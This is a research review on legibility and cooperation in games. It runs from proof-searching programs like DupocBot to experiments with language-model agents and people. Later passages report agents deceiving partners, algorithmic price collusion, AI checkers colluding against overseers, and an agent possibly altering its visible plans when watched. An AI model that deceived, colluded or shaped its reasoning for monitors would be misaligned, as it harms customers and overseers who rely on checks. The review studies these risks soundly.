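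Readable programs can also enforce unequal bargains. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) point out in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* that two different programs can be written to recognise each other. Suppose program P cooperates with program Q 40% of the time, Q always cooperates with P, and both defect against everything else. P then averages 4.2 points and Q averages 1.2. Q's owner has no reason to switch, because any other program would get at most 1 point against P.

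Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could guarantee on their own. So even when both players can read each other's programs in full, their payoffs may be as unequal as with Axelrod's bully.

### A program that looks for a proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent's code does, not how it is written, so an extra blank line would make no difference. One example is DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), from Critch and colleagues in 2022. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot.

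The code takes only a few lines, but it is hard to see what two copies will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress and then to mutual defection. In fact they cooperate, provided that they may search for long enough proofs. The explanation relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

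1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If a short enough proof of this statement existed, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two moves swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's, because Löb's theorem now leads to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. The table gives each program's move against four opponents, assuming a generous limit on the length of proofs.

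| Program | Always cooperate | Always defect | Exact copy | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| DupocBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Critch and colleagues left open the problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it four years later for one particular proof system. Their system treats the two moves alike, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches must therefore both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because DupocBot would then cooperate even though CupodBot had proved that it defects. So both searches fail, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With Axelrod's payoffs, DupocBot gets 5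 points and CupodBot gets 0.

Shortness, openness and predictability are therefore separate properties. DupocBot and CupodBot are short and anyone can read them, but it took specialists years to work out how they play against each other. A very long program is easy to predict if every branch ends in the same move.

How easy a program is to predict also depends on the reader. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects only against the exact text of CupodBot and cooperates with everyone else. A person can see immediately that it will cooperate with DupocBot. But DupocBot needs a proof, and CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search fails. Nobody knows whether a proof of that failure fits within DupocBot's limit. If it doesn't, DupocBot will defect even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

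### Running the opponent's program

In practice, programs have struggled to use each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A tournament the following year gave entrants a safe, built-in way to simulate their opponents.

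Simulation can also cause a regress, because a program may simulate an opponent that is simulating it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) describes a solution that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. If the probability of cooperating without simulating is 10%, a chain of simulations between two copies of the program runs for ten steps on average. The chain always ends when one copy cooperates without simulating, and every earlier step copies that move. At this setting, the program defects 90% of the time against a program that always defects.

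This strategy is much like tit-for-tat, but for a game with only one round. It is short, its partner doesn't have to be an exact copy of it, and a reader can work out what it will do without using a theorem from logic.

Language models can now read strategies that would have been hard for the programs of 2013 to analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced all other names in the code with random strings. Strategies that make random choices were harder to predict.

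The test covers only part of what a partner needs to know. The correct answer is the same for always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell which strategies retaliate or for how long.

### How much does a player need to see?

Players can often read each other only partly. Bachi and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had talked for 30 minutes before a prisoner's dilemma could predict each other's choices quite accurately. After only ten minutes, they predicted less well and cooperated less. Talking may also have made them like each other more. In a television game show with a similar choice, 42% of players cooperated. Both players cooperated in 21% of games, slightly more than the 17.6% expected if their choices were unrelated. In a similar show, players who had promised to cooperate were more likely to do so,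 but only if the host had not asked for the promise.

Bachi and colleagues model this as "real talk". Each player chooses a strategy, and the conversation then reveals it to the other player with probability *p*. Otherwise, the other player learns nothing. Unlike cheap talk, real talk never conveys anything false. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

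The main example is a strategy called "nice". A nice player cooperates only after learning that the other player is also nice. If players always learn each other's strategies (*p* = 1), then against any of the three strategies, nice does at least as well as always cooperating or always defecting, and sometimes better. If *p* is lower and the players learn about each other independently, two nice players average 1 + 2*p* points each. A nice player who switched to always defecting would get only 1, so the pair is stable even if *p* is tiny. But both players cooperate in only *p*² of games, which is a quarter of them at *p* = 0.5.

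A more trusting strategy would be to cooperate both when a player learns nothing about the other and when it recognises that the other uses the same strategy. Two players using this strategy always cooperate and earn 3 points each. A defector gets 4 points if the other player learns nothing and 1 if it is detected, which happens with probability *p*, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. Defecting therefore gains nothing as long as *p* is at least 1/3, so full cooperation is possible even if players fail to read each other up to two-thirds of the time.

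Duclaux and colleagues use a different model of partial transparency. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, rather than the opponent's code. It works out which of the listed programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability reaches a threshold that the researchers call caution. If the combined probability is 0.7, for example, the program cooperates at a caution of 0.6 but not at 0.8.

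Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose two companies' agents know that they use the same base model, but either company could secretly substitute a version that defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their program's behaviour without the other noticing, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. An announcement likewise doesn't help if its author would write the same thing whatever they planned to do.

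Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs in their experiments, including DupocBot, CupodBot, always cooperate and always defect. Each player scored 2 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. They calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. When programs could fully identify each other, every simulated population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

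They then varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. In one version of the experiment, the information depended on how similarly two programs behaved; in the other, it depended on how similar their code was. Cooperation rose abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

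More cautious programs needed more information to cooperate fully. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation first became possible at a transparency of 0.14 with information about behaviour and 0.07 with information about the code. At a caution of 1, it required complete transparency with either kind of information. Below these thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

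The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about proofs that remains unsettled. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The low threshold for information about code may be especially fragile, because in an open contest someone could submit a program that looks almost exactly like DupocBot but defects. Similar code would then be much weaker evidence of similar behaviour.

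Duclaux and colleagues don't assume that this cooperation is desirable. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another's work or argue against it. Each system might gain by reporting the other, but both achieve their own goals better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on the checks, so a designer would want the systems to know less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on advanced language models, but their experiments cover only small programs.

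### Strategies written in plain language

Glass used nine strategies written as short English documents instead of code. In each round, one player is the "dictator" and either shares 60 units equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself.

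Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less than the last, and values *v* units at the natural logarithm of 1 + *v*. A share of 30 is then worth 3.43 points and the full 60 units 4.11. Once two players have each been dictator, their totals form a prisoner's dilemma. They get 6.87 points each if both share and 4.11 each if both take. If only one takes, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer 3.43.

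| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who are not too generous to others | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
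| Intelligence | Strategies that respond to the recipient in a non-trivial way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones, which were also the shortest and easiest to understand. One of these, Generous, reads in full "I always SHARE," and four of the nine strategies took everything from it. Being perfectly understood did not help Generous, just as announcing "always cooperate" did not help in the repeated game.

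A conditional cooperator, however, benefits from being understood. If a dictator wrongly classifies such a strategy as selfish and takes everything, the strategy's owner loses 3.43 points. If the strategy misreads a selfish recipient and shares, its owner loses 0.68 points, about a fifth as much. This ratio follows from the payoffs and is not a measured effect. If every unit were worth the same, the owner would lose 30 units in either case.

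A strategy written in plain language can be short and open yet leave some of its behaviour unspecified. Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, the rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. The language model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass defends this as what anyone who writes such a rule probably intends, but acknowledges that the choice comes from the judge rather than the strategy. DupocBot's rule is similarly circular, but Löb's theorem determines the outcome.

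Different judges mostly read the documents in the same way. Glass had two other language models repeat all 81 decisions. One agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and the other in 78. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a particular strategy was too generous to selfish players.

Players can also understand each other and still fail to cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Each shares with Mirror, which shares back, but Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other because they differ in how they treat Generous. Wording their strategies more clearly would not change this.

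Glass's paper is a single-author preprint, and the ranking depends on which nine strategies took part. Each decision is a single choice by a judge who has read both documents, so nobody learns during a game. The results therefore concern whether readable strategies cooperate, not how soon they do. The judge also applies each document as written, so a player can't publish one strategy and follow another.

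### Players that learn while reading each other

Hutter studied learners that can predict each other's moves. Each uses a strategy like Oesterheld's program but has to learn the probabilities in it. One probability determines how often a learner bases its move on a prediction of the opponent's move. The other three determine how often it cooperates when it makes no prediction, when it predicts cooperation and when it predicts defection. At each of 1,000 steps, the learners play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and then adjust their probabilities.

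Ordinary learners, which ignore the opponent's learning, ended up defecting even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's cooperative program. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. Against a partner who nearly always copies, a learner scores slightly higher by cooperating unconditionally than by copying the partner's occasional defections. Both learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which removes the partner's reason to cooperate.

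Learners that used LOLA to influence each other's updates avoided this. In games where mutual cooperation gives 30 points and mutual defection 10, the best-performing pairs averaged 29.8. In Hutter's study, only the ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma failed to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as showing that transparent learners don't cooperate. The learners had to consider how their own strategy affected what the opponent learned, as well as being able to read the opponent's strategy.

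In chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, transparency helped much less. Mutual cooperation was again worth 30 points, but if both players went straight, each lost 30. Evenly matched LOLA learners typically averaged about 20, which is the average when one player always gives way to the other. When one learner projected its opponent's learning three times as far ahead, it averaged 33 points and its opponent 9.8. With a cruder version of the method and very long projections, each learner predicted that the other would give way, and both went straight.

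In each of ten stages, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents running the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's code during play, and each agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

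In the first stage, the programs made considerable use of their opponents' code. Later programs read it much less and relied more on the moves played so far. They also became simpler, with fewer branches, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still took each other's programs into account, since a language model that compared successive programs classified only 9.9% of the later ones as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents now did most of their reading between games, so their programs no longer needed to read code during play.

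Open code did not prevent deception. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the other player, though on average these agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of the three types of agent, both the honest cooperators and the deceivers could persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

The move towards simpler programs fits Axelrod's view of tit-for-tat, but that strategy probably appeared many times in Kimi K2's training data. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins and no standard strategy is as well known, the programs mostly grew more complex from one stage to the next. Payoff-maximising agents did best in this game and displaced both other types in the simulated populations.

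## Language-model agents and deployed AI systems

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, language models wrote programs and the programs made the moves. In a deployed agent, the model itself usually chooses each action, based on its instructions and the record so far. It has no short text that another agent could read as its strategy, so the other agent has to infer its strategy from what it says and what it has done.

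### Messages between models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired agents that ran the same small model and had them play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message before every round. The table shows how often agents in the prisoner's dilemma changed their move from one round to the next.

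| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% |

Cooperation rose too. Depending on the game, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points.

Some of the messages' effect had nothing to do with their content, so that part cannot have come from telling each agent what the other would do. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text lowered it slightly more than the real message did. But when the researchers presented the unrelated text as the partner's message, all four models switched more,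 so content did matter when a model took the text for its partner's words.

Behaviour can also be predictable without being steady. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents changed their move after every round, a pattern that is easy to predict once noticed. They did this even in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. These small models may tend not to repeat their last answer. If so, the messages partly corrected this tendency, which had little to do with strategic uncertainty.

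### Stated plans and actual moves

Larger models often announce one move and make another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents at a time through ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, read all the announcements and then chose its actual move. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

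| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so a player gains little from a false announcement. The Diner's Dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma for five people who split a restaurant bill. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who switches to the expensive dish always gains 3.8 points and lowers each of the others' scores by 1.2.

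Groups of five GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. Groups of five Llama agents broke their word just as often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A listener who noticed this could have predicted Llama's orders almost perfectly by reversing every announcement, so the rate of broken promises is a poor measure of how much a listener can learn from announcements.

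Honest announcements don't guarantee cooperation either. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT agents, about nine in ten first-round announcements were false. By the fourth round, both models truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, so the agents could predict that everyone would defect. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but everyone kept earning 2 points.

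A single Llama agent did much worse in groups with GPT or Claude agents. It averaged 0.82 points with four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, these scores imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama behaved as though announcements were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When Llama heard the other announcements before making its own, its averages fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

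### People talking to a model

Messages worked much better between people and GPT-5.2. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, with either no chat, one chat before each game, or a chat before every round. A fourth group played against other people and chatted with them before every round. The table gives the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated.

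| | Games 1–3 | Games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83% | 82% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 65% | 70% |

This is unusually direct evidence about how quickly people learn to cooperate. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, whether or not it could chat. Without chat, only 50% to 65% of people did the same, depending on the game. They became more cooperative with practice but never caught up with people who could chat, who cooperated more from the first round of each game. A single conversation was enough to produce this higher cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that this is because the model is predictable. It starts by cooperating, follows the rule it states and rarely defects first, so there is little need to restore cooperation in later conversations.

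The experiment can't show which part of the conversation helped. About one in five of the statements people made before a game set out a rule for the whole game, and the others could have helped by creating goodwill. The people who couldn't chat were also in a different city from those who chatted with the model, although Anwar and Georgalos expected little difference between the two groups of students.

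People almost always cooperated after promising to, but carried out only about half of their threats when the partner defected. Announcing tit-for-tat combines a promise to cooperate with a threat to defect, so a partner would have had more reason to believe the promise than the threat.

### Telling a model its opponent's rule

If strategic uncertainty makes models slow to cooperate, a model that knows its opponent's rule should cooperate sooner. Researchers have begun to build parts of such a test. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a repeated game in which the model learns that its opponent is one of two types. One type plays action A 28% of the time and the other plays it 63% of the time. For a player who starts with even odds, three As in a row make the second type 92% likely, so the moves identify the opponent quickly. The paper's subtitle attributes the models'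 difficulties to "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions", meaning that a model may see the evidence without drawing the right conclusion, or draw the right conclusion without acting on it.

However, that game can't show whether knowing a rule encourages cooperation, because neither type responds to what the model does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to both would be to defect.

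*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) has the model read the history and pick, from a fixed list, the label that best describes the opponent's strategy. A separate procedure then simulates how the game would continue against that strategy and selects the move. This method resembles the follower in the theory of learning and has the same weakness, because an opponent whose behaviour fits nothing on the list still receives a label from it. Another prompt, written for a different game, has the model predict the opponent's next move and compare its own two options. In a prisoner's dilemma, that comparison favours defection every time unless the model also considers later rounds.

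The cleaner experiment suggested for people, in which only half of the players are told their opponent's rule, would be easy to run with models playing against tit-for-tat. Some runs should give a false description of the opponent's rule, since a model might cooperate only because it associates the words "tit-for-tat" with texts in which people cooperate.

### Repetition, records, mediators and contracts

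Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models, each with instructions to maximise its own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games in every combination. In single rounds, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then changed the rules of the encounter in four ways:

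- With **repetition**, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- With **reputation**, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With **mediation**, a player could hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everybody knew.
- With **contracts**, players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

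In the next table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives results for a simulated population in which models that score well become more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | – |
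| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 points if the other player also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as defecting, so a player never does worse by delegating than by defecting. A contract could instead make a lone defector transfer 2 points to the cooperator. Defecting alone would then earn 1 point and cooperating alone 2, so cooperating would be the better move whatever the other player did.

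Mediators and contracts both provide short rules that everyone can read in advance, and both work better than repetition, where players have to work out each other's strategy. However, nobody can break a mediator's plan or an accepted contract, so the improvement may come from the commitment and owe little to how easy the rule is to understand. This makes the comparison uncertain evidence that simple, announced strategies are easier to learn to cooperate with.

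Reputation was surprisingly poor at producing cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner whose record showed cooperation in the last round than with one who had no record yet, and the fuller record reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra information, or the way they worded it, did more harm than good. Uncertainty about the other players came up in 58% of the models' explanations under reputation.

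### Why these agents are hard to read

A partner trying to learn tit-for-tat needs to see only how it responds to cooperation and to defection. A language model's next move can depend on every word of its instructions, on the whole conversation and on chance. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that the model Mixtral, given the same prompt and the same history of an opponent that had always cooperated, sometimes played a mostly cooperative strategy that defected about 20% of the time and sometimes an aggressive one that defected about 80% of the time. An opponent that had learned to deal with one of these strategies could face the other in the next game.

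Wording that doesn't change the payoffs also affects how agents behave. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that models cooperated more consistently in their main training language. In Lorè and colleagues' study, messages made agents less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and in all five the instructions described the game as a social or team situation.

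A model's own explanation may not help much in predicting its move. Tewolde and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was best in every case, but then chose its move at random to "stay unpredictable". They also had GPT-5.2 check the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, one of which, wanting a strategy that others could read, almost never appeared. Models that cooperate evidently don't do so by following Axelrod's advice about clarity, or at least they rarely mention it.

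### Making agents easier to read

Developers could ask an agent to publish its policy. Researchers have tested this where a program or a judge carries out the published text, as in the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and by Glass. Glass proposes adding published strategies to the mechanisms in *CoopEval* to show how much of a mediator's success comes from players understanding each other and how much from the mediator's commitment. But players in Glass's tournament can't depart from what they publish. To separate the effects of understanding and commitment, some models would have to publish a policy and remain free to break it. Shi and colleagues' results give little reason to trust such a policy without checking it against the model's moves.

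Another proposal is to give agents lasting identities and public records. The reputation games tested such records on a small scale, with poor results, but people use records well enough that better-designed ones might help models too. A good record in one game could also mislead partners in another. Claude kept every announcement in one of Shi and colleagues' games but broke most of them in another. Even a record from the same game may be out of date if the owner can change the model or its instructions while keeping the same name.

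Binding agreements have the best results so far, but they need somebody to enforce them and can be hard to write. In the trust game, where one player invests and the other may share the return, only about half to two-thirds of most models' proposed contracts gave the players a reason to cooperate, though 83% of Claude's did. Promising payments alone may not be enough. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that players who can each commit to payments without the other's consent will still not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

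A developer could also wrap a simple rule around a complex model. S# does something like this by following one plan at a time and describing it in a sentence. With a language model, a few lines of code could play tit-for-tat while the model handled the conversation and explained the rule. The partner would then need to understand only the code. This combination is still a proposal, and its main drawback is that the rule may not suit every situation. In Crandall and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, tit-for-tat did poorly outside the prisoner's dilemma. The developer would have to decide which situations the rule should cover and what the system should do in the rest.

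GPT-5.2 came close to behaving like such an agent without a wrapper. Tit-for-tat described its moves better than any other single strategy in all three of Anwar and Georgalos's groups, though tit-for-tat's estimated share ranged from 47% to 90%. A wrapper would guarantee this behaviour for as long as the owner left the code unchanged.

### Exploitation and collusion

A predictable agent may be easier to exploit. Llama lost most of its earnings by responding to announcements in a way that suited the other models. People may become exploitable too. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who chatted with a person. The estimate is rough, because someone whose partner never defects has no chance to show whether they would retaliate. If it is right, a model that began to defect could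 have earned 37 points a round from these people instead of 30, while they earned nothing.

Predictable retaliation largely removes this danger, but the agents may then cooperate when other people would prefer that they didn't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

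Price-setting is the standard example of cooperation that harms others. Suppose two sellers face Axelrod's payoffs, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. A seller could announce a tit-for-tat rule: "I charge the high price, and if you cut yours, I will cut mine next week." If both keep to the high price, each earns 2 points a week more than if both charged the low price, at their customers' expense. The features that make the rule easy to learn also make it easier for the sellers to settle on the high price.

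Sellers may not need to announce their behaviour to learn to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts temporarily, then gradually returned to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models also set high prices without being instructed to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

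These results slightly weaken the case against legibility, since algorithms can collude without publishing anything. Hiding the agents' rules from each other therefore doesn't reliably protect customers.

### Legible to whom?

Agents can adapt to each other in ways that the people responsible for them barely understand. Anwar and Georgalos describe a study by Kasberger and colleagues in which Q-learners adapted to each other's behaviour and sustained cooperation, partly through a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. A manager looking for tit-for-tat could easily have missed this strategy.

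In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the researchers could read each agent's private plan, but the other agents couldn't. Reading the plans would often have exposed a false announcement before the agent acted on it. In the games where GPT and Llama most often failed to do what they had announced, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the private plan. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements did, so an overseer who relied on the plans would have missed nearly all of them. The plans are also text generated by the model, and an agent told that its overseer was reading them might write different ones.

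What an overseer should share with other agents depends on the task. When two delivery companies' agents have to agree on who uses a loading bay, a rule both can read is useful and harms nobody. When sellers compete, a regulator might want to see each seller's pricing rule but keep it from the rival. Duclaux and colleagues argue that a designer may also want AI systems to have less information about each other when one checks another's work.
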